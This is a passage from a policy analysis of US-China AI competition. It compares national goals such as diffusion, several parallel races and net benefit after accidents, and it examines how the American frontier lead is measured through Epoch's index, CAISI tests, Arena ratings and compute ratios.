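A theory of denial makes better use of the lead. Denial succeeds if American hospitals, banks and water companies keep working when China attacks. Engineers can test much of this beforehand by hiring people to attack the systems with the best available model. China could respond by tricking employees into giving up their passwords, which better code does little to prevent. A government relying on denial should therefore measure its success by whether services keep running rather than by how many flaws it has fixed.

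The repairs also protect Chinese hospitals that use the same software. Under a theory of cooperation, this protection is part of the success because both countries have fewer break-ins. An official who looked only at the gap between the two countries might see no gain, even though patients in both were safer.

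## Choosing among goals other than being first

A government that stops defining success as being first needs another goal. Analysts have proposed spreading AI through the economy faster than rivals do, competing in several races at once, and keeping as much of AI's benefit as possible after subtracting the damage it causes. Each goal would lead a government to spend differently. The best choice depends partly on how AI develops, which nobody knows yet.

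### Diffusion as a marathon

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong AI race. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he says national security circles picture a sprint, in which the first country to build AGI wins within a few years. He expects a marathon, in which countries spread AI through their economies. He told the South China Morning Post in *China vs. USA* (2026) that this would take decades and have "no obvious finish line".

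Ding classes AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in almost every industry, and becomes more valuable as people invent other things to go with it. Those inventions take time. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one big electric motor but kept the old belts and shafts gained little. Owners saved more after they rearranged the whole building around many small motors. Ding says electricity did not raise American productivity until four decades after the first dynamo.

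Ding's evidence comes from past industrial revolutions. In the late 1700s, British ironmakers developed the Cort puddling process, which made wrought iron cheap. Ding told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that iron goods were a small part of Britain's exports and earned it little monopoly profit. The process mainly affected growth from about 1815, after cheap iron had led to precision machining and iron machinery. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Ding credits Britain's rise to the slower spread of machinery through the whole economy, while many people credit cotton textiles. Britain's rivals had better universities for engineers, but Britain's mechanics' institutes taught technical skills to a much wider group of people.

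The United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914 although it was, as Ding told The Wire China, "very far from the scientific research frontier". Britain and Germany led in chemical innovation, but American manufacturers were better at using machine tools to cut parts precisely enough to fit any machine of the same model. Ding writes in China Leadership Monitor that they applied these tools across most of their industries. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, extends the argument to the late twentieth century, when the United States kept its lead over Japan by spreading new technology more widely.

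Cars followed a similar pattern. CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* describes how French and German engineers gave the early car its steering wheel and a better carburettor. But Europe had few suitable roads, and companies such as Daimler built less than one vehicle per worker, so cars stayed expensive and few people bought them. Americans later made cars cheap enough for farmers to buy.

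These cases show that a country can trail others in invention and still become richer than they are. They are weaker evidence that diffusion was the cause. The United States of 1900 also had far more people than Britain and plenty of land, coal and iron, so it might have overtaken Britain even with worse machine tools. And there have been only a few industrial revolutions, so even a theory that fits all of them has been tested only a few times.

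### What a diffusion policy would do

Most of Ding's RAND paper is about how to carry out a national diffusion strategy. In his interview with the South China Morning Post, he suggests judging a country by how well it spreads breakthroughs from places like Stanford and OpenAI to small and medium-sized businesses in Iowa or in an inland Chinese province such as Qinghai. He considers human capital the key to this. A machine shop in Dubuque with fifteen employees gains little from a better model if nobody there can connect it to the order book or spot a mistake in its price quotes, and it might gain more from an evening course for two employees.

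The United States already has organisations that could teach such courses. SeedAI's *AI Ready America Workshop Report*, based on a meeting of about 100 experts, lists small-business centres, libraries, community colleges and the Cooperative Extension System, which has long brought university research to farmers. The experts found that these networks lacked the staff, training and lasting funds for the job.

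The Trump administration's Action Plan also calls slow adoption the main thing holding AI back. Ding gives it some credit for this, but he compares the plan to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds to death. He thinks the administration has harmed the diffusion of AI in America much more than it has helped.

A government that adopts this goal can't assume it is ahead. Ding told the Senate in 2023 that China's weak diffusion capacity left it far from being a science and technology superpower (*National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*). But the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggested that China "may already be years ahead" in deploying AI, because it had put the technology into ports, power grids, factories and hospitals. Both could be right, because Beijing can order a port to install AI much more easily than it can teach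 many small firms to use it.

Diffusion is also more a strategy than a goal. Ding values it because it produces long-run economic growth, which supports a country's diplomatic and military influence. A government would therefore do better to state its goal as higher output per worker.

### Whether AI will break the pattern

Unlike electric motors, AI may soon do much of the work of designing better versions of itself, which could break Ding's pattern in two ways.

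First, AI could bring the gains sooner by helping to invent the other things needed to achieve them. That would change Ding's timetable without refuting his argument. Even if the gains take eight years to arrive instead of forty, the country that uses AI more widely will still get more of them.

Second, research could become the most valuable use of AI, letting the country with the best models extend its lead. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government, consider this possibility in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). They write that if AI can improve itself until it far outpaces people, "even a narrow lead could prove decisive". If progress instead plateaus for a while, they think adoption should take priority over enormous frontier projects.

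Ding's case therefore depends on the intelligence explosion not happening, or on followers being able to copy its results. History can't settle this, because none of the earlier technologies could do research. But even an AI that was brilliant at research would need factories, clinical trials and trained staff before its discoveries made anyone richer, so a country that neglected diffusion would be slow to benefit from being first.

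### Five races at once

In *The Real AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, July 2025), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of RAND argue that the United States is in at least five races with China. They don't think governments should choose between a sprint and a marathon. The table follows their summary of the article, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

| Race | The American problem | What they want Washington to do |
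|---|---|---|
| To innovate at the frontier | Chinese models are only months behind, and openness makes theft easier | Help laboratories get compute, energy and talent; enforce export controls; tighten security |
| To bring AI into national security | Agencies buy slowly and lack early access to new models | Develop applications jointly with AI companies |
| To bring AI into the economy | China leads in installing industrial robots, and American job losses could cause unrest | Give tax credits and grants for industrial AI; retrain workers; strengthen unemployment benefits |
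| To build the world's AI stack | Investors favour rich partners, which leaves many poorer countries to China | Back data centres and cloud access in emerging markets |
| To the bottom on safety | Both countries are tempted to cut corners | Rehearse disasters; share information about incidents with China |

Kahl and Mitre warn that the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose the broader contest. Their list of separate races makes some vague claims about winning easier to check. In May 2025, David Sacks said that the need "to win the AI race" justified exporting advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Such a sale helps in the race to build the world's AI stack. It may hurt in the race to innovate, because when chips are scarce, exports leave fewer for American laboratories, and because foreign data centres may be easier to steal from.

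But Kahl and Mitre don't say which race should take priority when two of them conflict. They want both strict export controls and more American computing in Africa, Asia and Latin America, but each new data centre abroad is another place where the controls can fail. Speed at the frontier also conflicts with safety. RAND researchers who modelled the race to AGI found that incentives will keep favouring faster development until countries have a way to coordinate.

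A country can set priorities by asking how much a rival's progress harms it in each race. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* draws a similar distinction between arms races and what it calls platform and innovation races, in which the total value grows and several countries can win. By this test, the United States has to watch China closely in the military race, because the gap between them is what matters there, but it can concentrate on its own firms in the economic race.

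Safety is different because both countries can lose at once. If someone uses AI to design a pathogen that starts a pandemic, a larger share of the cloud market will not make up for the harm to either country. A government should therefore avoid trading increments of safety for gains in the other four races. It can decide what level of danger it will not accept and compete within that limit.

A country can treat the remaining races similarly, setting a minimum for each and putting its spare effort into the one it cares about most. For the Gulf sale, Washington might require data centres secure enough to keep out Chinese spies and a guarantee that American buyers wouldn't wait longer for chips. If the sale met both conditions, officials could approve it for the sake of market share. This works better than counting the races a country leads, because it could lead in four and still lose a war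 through weakness in the fifth.

A government that sets minimums must still decide how much of one gain to give up for another. Lawfare argues that talk of a race makes officials abandon the cost-benefit analysis they apply to every other technology. Applying that analysis to AI as a whole gives a third possible goal.

### Counting gains after costs

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Jackson (2026) adopts Kahl and Mitre's five races and proposes a single test for all of them. The winner is whoever accumulates the most net benefit over time, meaning the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson accepts Ding's comparison to a marathon but thinks Ding neglects how much the damage AI does to a country can slow it down.

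He expects the damage to be a permanent feature of using AI, based on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, even with ordinary safety devices, in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. The second is tight coupling, which means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Perrow called these accidents normal because they come from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

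AI agents can add to both properties. Jackson imagines an agent that orders a part thousands of times instead of once. A human clerk at the supplier would probably telephone to check. If the supplier also uses an agent, that agent might accept the order, book a hundred lorries and cancel deliveries to a hospital before anyone checks. This could happen even if neither agent is malicious and each has passed its own safety tests.

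A hypothetical example shows how a country that gets advanced AI first can end up with less. Northland gets it at the start of a decade, and Southland gets it two years later. AI then brings each country $100 billion a year in benefits. Northland spends an extra $100 billion to get there first and takes no special precautions. Everyday accidents, misuse and disruption cost it $30 billion a year. Southland spends $10 billion a year on training, backups and manual controls, which keep its everyday losses to $20 billion a year. In the sixth year, an AI failure spreads through both countries' power grids. It costs Northland $250 billion and Southland $80 billion, because Southland's engineers can still run the grid by hand.

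| Invented figures, in billions of dollars over ten years | Northland | Southland | Northland with Southland's precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Extra cost of being first | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Everyday losses | −300 | −160 | −200 |
| Precautions | 0 | −80 | −100 |
| Grid failure | −250 | −80 | −80 |
| Net benefit | 350 | 480 | 520 |

Northland would have finished ahead, 600 to 560, if the grid had not failed. With these numbers, Southland has the better strategy only if the chance of such a failure during the decade is above about 24%. The more important result, in the last column, is that Northland would have done best by being both fast and careful, so its mistake was to skip the precautions. Speed is to blame only to the extent that it makes precautions harder to take, which it may well do, since engineers need time to learn how a new system fails.

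### How much a small advantage in resilience is worth

Jackson claims that even a modest advantage can let a competitor that comes second in the short run win in the long run. In his illustration, the runner-up starts later but eventually overtakes the leader with costs only 5% lower.

How long it takes depends on how much of the benefit the costs consume. Call each country's yearly benefit 1, the leader's yearly cost *c*, and its head start *h* years. The leader gains 1 − *c* a year, and the runner-up gains 1 − 0.95*c*. The runner-up draws level *h*(1 − 0.95*c*) ÷ 0.05*c* years after the leader began. With a head start of two years, that gives:

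| Share of benefits lost to costs | Years until the runner-up draws level |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 6 |
| 50% | 42 |
| 10% | 362 |

A 5% advantage is very valuable if AI's benefits barely exceed its damage, and almost worthless if accidents are a minor nuisance. Jackson describes four futures, ranging from occasional small fires to a firestorm in which the damage from AI greatly exceeds its benefits, and he accepts that resilience is less critical in the better ones.

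His two worse futures leave open why a country wouldn't switch off AI that does it more harm than good. The most likely reason is that the people who profit from AI are not the ones it harms. For example, a company may make money from an agent that disrupts deliveries across a whole region. A country may also be harmed by agents that foreigners run, even if it uses none itself, and in that case only resilience will help.

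Jackson also argues that countries that never joined the sprint could do well, because they can learn from the leaders' mistakes, buy a more mature product, and avoid the debts that the leaders ran up to get there first. Americans already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on developing advanced AI. A follower loses these advantages if the leader keeps the technology to itself for long, and the follower will still face any damage that spreads across its borders.

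Many of the precautions he lists are dull and cheap. A firm can cap the number of orders an AI agent may place in an hour, give it access only to what it needs, and keep a switch that stops it. A power company can keep the equipment and staff to run without AI. A data centre operator can build in a way to shut down one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off other customers.

Firms may underinvest in such measures, because a firm that protects itself can still suffer when a careless neighbour fails. American researchers worried about the same problem in protecting infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This problem gives governments a reason to get involved, but Jackson found that neither the United States nor China treats managing AI risk as a source of national advantage. The European Union puts much more weight on safety but isn't seeking an advantage over anyone.

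Net benefit is an attractive national goal because a government can't meet it by winning a contest that leaves its people worse off. It needs some additions, though. No sum of money offsets human extinction, so a government would still need a separate limit on catastrophic risk. Jackson deliberately ignores how gains and losses are shared, so his total could rise while most citizens became worse off. A country could also have the larger net benefit and still be unable to defend itself.

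### Eight possible futures

The case for each goal depends on guesses about the future, which Sullivan and Feldman try to make explicit. They begin by defining American success as using AI to strengthen national security, broadly shared prosperity and democratic values, at home and among allies. Their essay names outcomes, which most official American texts do not, but it sets no numerical targets or dates for them.

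They then ask three questions. Will AI progress to superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", hitting limits for a while and remaining much better at some tasks than others? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard for rivals to copy? And is China racing for the frontier, or planning to imitate and spread what others invent? Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

| World | How far AI goes | Catching up | China | Main American task |
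|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it; avoid losing control |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Use a commanding lead responsibly, slowing down where safety requires it |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Build resilience while keeping up at the frontier |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences; spread American systems |
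| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Sustain a long innovation race; spread AI at home and abroad |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into safe, broadly shared gains |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Win a race to spread AI abroad |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

Being first is the dominant policy goal only in World One, where Sullivan and Feldman would consider a new Manhattan Project. The frontier still matters in several other worlds, but there the United States either has a secure lead or can't keep one for long. Diffusion is a leading task in Worlds Four, Five, Seven and Eight. They include managing risk or building resilience in some form in every world except the eighth, which makes it the most dependable goal.

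Sullivan and Feldman use "diffusion" a little differently from Ding. They define it as the spread of AI systems abroad, though in some of their worlds they also want wider use at home, while Ding means the spread of AI through a country's own economy. If the United States equipped half the offices in Nairobi with American AI while machine shops in Iowa went without, it would be succeeding by Sullivan and Feldman's definition but failing by Ding's.

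The worlds aren't equally likely, so counting them is only a start. Someone who put the chance of superintelligence at 20%, of hard catch-up at 50% and of a Chinese race at 30% would give World One a 3% chance if the three answers were independent. But the answers aren't independent. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, which would turn World Two into something like World One. On the same numbers, Worlds One and Two together have a 10% chance. A government may reasonably spend heavily to prepare for a 10% chance if the loss would be permanent.

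Sullivan and Feldman therefore advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, make policies that suit it, and hedge against the most dangerous of the others. They leave the choice of world to the reader. The short American lead suggests that catching up has been fairly easy so far, and Beijing has not publicly committed itself to reaching AGI first. If both remain true, the United States is heading for World Four or World Eight. Diffusion matters in both, however the argument about superintelligence is settled. In World Four, the United States would also need strong defences, because others would soon have superintelligence too.

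To hedge, Sullivan and Feldman ask which policies would work in several possible futures and which ones a government could reverse. Training workers and building power stations easily meet these criteria. Sullivan and Feldman also name basic research, advanced manufacturing and alliances as useful in most futures. Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compare six types of national strategy in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, then look for similar "no-regret steps".

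Other policies work well in only one world. A Manhattan Project for AI would waste a lot of money in World Eight, though Congress could stop funding it. Publishing the weights of leading American models might be the best policy in World Seven, where rivals would copy the models anyway and the United States would want everyone to build on its systems. But if the country turned out to be in World One, it couldn't take the weights back.

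## Measuring the lead at the frontier

Sullivan and Feldman's choice among eight worlds depends partly on how easily China can catch up, which people usually judge by the size of the American lead. In April and May 2026, Bessent put the lead at three to six months, the government's testers at CAISI put it at about eight months, and Stanford researchers put it at 2.7% and wrote that it had nearly disappeared. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the three sources measured different things.

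### Counting the months

Analysts usually measure the lead by taking the follower's best score today, finding when the leader first scored that well, and counting the months since. Similarly, if Maya is 130 centimetres tall and her older brother reached that height two years ago, she is two years behind him.

Comparing AI models this way requires a single scale. The research group Epoch AI provides one in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch estimates together how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is, so the models don't all need to have taken the same tests. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150.

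Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and finds the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The longest lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, released 14 months earlier. The average leaves out most of 2026 because, when Epoch published it, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, from April 2025.

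Anyone can repeat the calculation for a newer model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The table, drawn from a later set of Epoch AI data, shows its score next to those of the American models that set records earlier that year.

| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex (US) | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 153.70–159.65 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (US) | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 156.10–161.24 |
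| GPT-5.5 Pro (US) | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 (US) | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 16 July 2026 | 157.33 | 154.74–159.70 |

Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on the day it came out, counting from 4 March, the last day when no American model was better. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro the next day, and it counts as better only because it scored 1.22 points higher than Kimi K3. If it had scored a quarter of a point less, Epoch's rule would have treated the two models as equal, and the lead would have been 2.8 months, counted from GPT-5.5 Pro. The intervals are about five points wide, so a quarter of a point is well within the error.

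The lead also grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model. No Chinese company in Epoch's data had done so by 1 September, so the lead had reached 5.9 months. Officials can get a small number by quoting the lead on the day of a Chinese release, or a large one by waiting until the day before the next. An average over a year or more is harder to manipulate.

Maya's parents might also ask when she will be as tall as her brother is now. The answer could be more than two years if he grew faster at her age than she is growing. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the forward-looking gap. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and projected that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview launched. That is about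 twice the lead measured by looking back from Kimi K3.

The projection is shaky because it relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and an early estimate for Kimi K3. Epoch later scored Kimi K3 almost two points higher, so China may catch up sooner than projected. But a hospital installing software fixes needs to know how long it has before an attacker gets a model as good as the one that found the flaws, and the forward-looking gap estimates this.

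### What government testers found

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. Like Epoch, the testers estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. They put the chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ at 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when the two are equal. They then rescaled ability so that every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task.

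On that scale, CAISI (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 a score of 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 12.5 times DeepSeek V4's, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 has an even chance. These are average scores, and the gap varies widely between tests.

| Test | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
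|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (not public) | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |

DeepSeek's own results suggested that its V4 model was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Epoch's data support CAISI's finding, with scores of 149 for V4 and 150 for GPT-5.

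But DeepSeek V4 may not have been China's best model. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days before V4 came out. Kimi K2.6 scores 151 on Epoch's index, which put it about five months behind by Epoch's rule. An analyst that week could therefore have put China eight months behind or five, depending on which Chinese model and whose scale they used.

CAISI also has an interest in the result, since it describes itself as a key part of its parent agency's efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". As precautions, its testers committed to the set of benchmarks before they saw the results, and they reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that they were running the model properly. They also reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

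Other evaluations also show American models ahead. CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025 but found that it still trailed the leading American models. In July 2026, CAISI reached a similar verdict on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Kimi K3 then seemed to overturn these verdicts. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking at 40% lower cost, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested the model's hacking skills with CAISI, their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the most recent frontier models with strong cyber skills. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it failed the hardest levels of a test of turning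 software flaws into working attacks, though it did better than GLM-5.2. It also helped with attacks without objecting, so a country whose models are well ahead of Kimi K3 could still have reason to worry about who downloads it.

### A gap of 2.7%

The ranking that Kimi K3 climbed comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena's operators turn the votes into scores modelled on chess ratings. Stanford HAI (2026) used these scores in its AI Index, an annual survey of the field. As of March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0 from TikTok's owner ByteDance, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of Dola-Seed's score. On this basis, Stanford HAI wrote that the gap had "effectively closed".

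The percentage is almost meaningless because Arena scores, like temperatures in Celsius, have an arbitrary zero. Adding 1,000 to every score would make the percentage gap 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would make it 8.4%, with no change in how good the models are.

Under the formula for chess ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56). Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. A 300-point gap would have given the American model about 85 votes in 100, so by this measure Chinese models have caught up a great deal.

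Epoch's index gives a different result for the same month. In mid-March 2026, the highest-scoring American model was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.55, and the highest-scoring Chinese model was Kimi K2.5, at 148.22. By Epoch's rule, the American lead was just over seven months. The difference of about 10 points could also be expressed as 7%.

Any lead in months can also be converted to points using the frontier's rate of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier analysis, which found that progress had nearly doubled in speed, implied about 15. At 15 points a year, a seven-month lead is about 9 points, or 6% of a score of 155. Most readers would take "6% behind" to mean that China had almost caught up and "seven months behind" to mean that it hadn't, although both describe the same gap.

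Converting points to months works only on average, because new models arrive in jumps. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. At the usual rate, an 8-point gain would take about seven months.

Arena and Epoch also measure different abilities. If an Arena user asks for help with a wedding speech, both models will probably write a good one, and the vote may depend on tone. A test that requires a proof or a working program separates models more clearly. The two rankings also order American companies differently. OpenAI was 22 points behind Anthropic on Arena in March 2026, but it led on Epoch's index. Epoch's data has no score for ByteDance's model, the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena.

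Stanford HAI adds that American and Chinese models have "traded places" at the top of the rankings several times since early 2025. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, says that no Chinese model had taken and held first place on Arena's overall board as of the page's last update. A Chinese model may have led briefly, as DeepSeek's R1 nearly did in February 2025, but the headlines suggest more than that. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, was still using the 2.7% figure in late September, when both countries had newer models than the ones it was based on.

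### How the measurements go wrong

Epoch dates models by their public release, but developers can use a model before they sell it. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. For this reason, its analyst adds two months to the American lead, which would raise Epoch's estimate from seven months to nine. The two months are a personal estimate, but they are at least plausible, since Anthropic's employees had some version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

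Whether to measure the lead from a model's release or from its first internal use depends on the goal. Release dates are right for economic comparisons, because a hospital can't benefit from a model it can't buy. Anyone worried about an intelligence explosion should count from the day a laboratory's own researchers started using the model, because they can use it to do AI research before it is released.

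Benchmarks also saturate: models score so close to 100% that the test can no longer separate them. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 both scored 96% on CAISI's 2024 mathematics test, which can't show whether one is far better than the other at harder problems. Saturation therefore makes the follower look closer than it is. Stanford HAI warns that tests their designers expected to last for years now saturate within months. Epoch's method helps by accounting for difficulty, but it can't make up for the lack of harder tests. Its uncertainty intervals are roughly twice as wide for Claude Fable 5 as for Kimi K2.6.

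A developer can also tune its model to the tests, which is easy when they are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Tuning is a likely cause, though the private tests may also cover skills in which open-weight models are weaker. SPAR (2026), a small research project, compared 194 developer-reported results with independent measurements. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. An analyst who compares an independent score for an American model with Moonshot's own score for Kimi K3 will therefore understate the American lead.

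Even a fair average hides differences between fields. Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and it led a ranking for web design. But scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. Of these, 24 tested vision or the ability to act as an agent, and none tested hacking or biology. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model at the time, on 19 of the 35. Someone who saw only those results might reasonably have concluded that China had caught up.

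The choice of index matters for the same reason. Agent tasks and coding make up 58% of the weight in the index published by the company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index, according to scaling01, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's. The shorter figure may be more useful to a firm that wants a coding agent, but it is little help in judging whether Chinese models can match American ones at finding flaws in a bank's software.

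Most of these errors make the American lead look shorter than it is. Adding ChinaTalk's two months to the 4.4 to 5.9 months by which Kimi K3 trailed that summer gives a lead in general ability of six to eight months. That is close to Epoch's long-run average and to CAISI's estimate.

### Compute as a second measure

Model scores measure the best system each country has built, but not how many copies of it the country can run or how many experiments its researchers can try, both of which depend on compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any single training run. A Chinese company may find enough chips to train one excellent model even if the country has too few to run that model in every office that wants it.

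Published estimates of the American advantage in AI compute measure different things and range from less than 4 to 1 up to 50 to 1. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, puts the ratio at 9 to 1. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose estimate ChinaTalk cites, puts it at about 16 to 1. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used 5 to 1.

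| Ratio | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | 80,000 Hours | AI computing power that each country makes |
| 16 to 1 | Institute for Progress, in ChinaTalk | Compute available to the top laboratories, including what Chinese ones rent abroad |
| 9 to 1 | Parrack | AI compute of the two countries |
| 5 to 1 | AI Futures Project | AI compute of the two countries, in an estimate that draws on 2025 spending |
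| 3.5 to 1 | Parrack | One leading American laboratory against one Chinese counterpart |

The ratio is largest for chip production because China also uses many American chips, which narrows the gap in available compute.

The ratios of 9 to 1 and 16 to 1 can both be right if America's top laboratories have a larger share of their country's compute than China's do. Suppose the United States has 900 units of compute and China has 100. If the top American laboratories use 450 of their country's units and the top Chinese ones use 28, the ratio is 9 to 1 between the countries and about 16 to 1 between the laboratories. These shares are invented, and different estimation methods may explain some of the difference. 80,000 Hours gives 16 to 1 as the ratio between the two countries, but it probably took that number from the estimate for laboratories.

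Parrack's 3.5 to 1 is harder to reconcile with the ratio of 16 to 1. If five American laboratories split 16 units of compute equally, each would have about three. For the ratio to be 3.5 to 1, a single Chinese laboratory would need nearly all of the one unit that China's top laboratories share. Either one Chinese company has most of that unit or, more likely, the two estimates don't cover the same companies and chips.

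A compute advantage can also be converted into a lead in months. The Institute for Progress estimates from past progress that a 16 to 1 advantage should by itself give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. At the same rate, 9 to 1 would give about ten months and 3.5 to 1 about six. The measured lead is shorter than 13 months partly because Chinese developers learn from American models. Another cause, according to the AI Futures Project, is that both countries' chips are divided among many companies and uses. For example, if five American laboratories each run the same failed experiment, they use five times the compute needed to learn its result.

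Extra compute therefore speeds up research less than proportionally. Parrack thinks a laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root. But the number of copies of a finished model that a country can run does grow in proportion to compute, so if both countries had equally good models and equally efficient software, nine times the compute would run nine times as many copies. Parrack describes these copies as AI workers and suggests that the United States could assign several AI defenders to every AI attacker China fields. That would require the chips' owners to use them for defense rather than for other work, such as making advertisements.

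### Choosing a measure for each goal

A government that wants to fix its software before China can attack it needs to know the forward-looking lead, in months, on hacking tests. The general average could badly mislead it, because a rival may be level in web design but far behind in finding software flaws, or the reverse.

If the goal is to reach an intelligence explosion first, officials should measure how well each country's models do AI research, starting when laboratories first use them internally. They also need to compare how much compute the leading laboratories have, because compute limits how many experiments each can run. National totals are less useful unless a government can make its companies pool their chips.

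National compute is a good measure for a government that wants to run as much AI as possible in its economy or armed forces. With nine times the chips, the United States could get more work out of its models than China even if Chinese models were just as good. A company that wants to sell chat assistants in Brazil should care about Arena votes and prices, because its customers choose between products much as Arena's voters do.

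For a government that only wants to hold a technical lead, the best single figure is the long-run average on Epoch's index, if it is given in points as well as months. Epoch found that before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, the frontier rose by 6 points a year. A seven-month lead then equaled 3.5 points, but at 14 points a year it equals about 8.

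## Measuring adoption, market share and overall rank

A country's lead at the frontier is a weak measure of whether its own people use AI or whether foreign customers choose its companies' products, so a government with those goals needs other indicators. The United States ranks much lower on some of these than it does at the frontier, and the data for China are often poor.

### The share of people who use AI

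Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks the United States 24th in the world for the share of people using generative AI, at 28.3%, based on a Microsoft estimate for the second half of 2025. Microsoft's latest estimate, reported in Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*, is 33.0%, which places the United States 21st.

| Period | United States | US rank | United Arab Emirates | World |
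|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 26.3% | 23rd | 59.4% | 15.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 24th | 64.0% | 16.3% |
| January to March 2026 | 31.3% | 21st | 70.1% | 17.8% |
| April to June 2026 | 33.0% | 21st | 73.3% | 18.8% |

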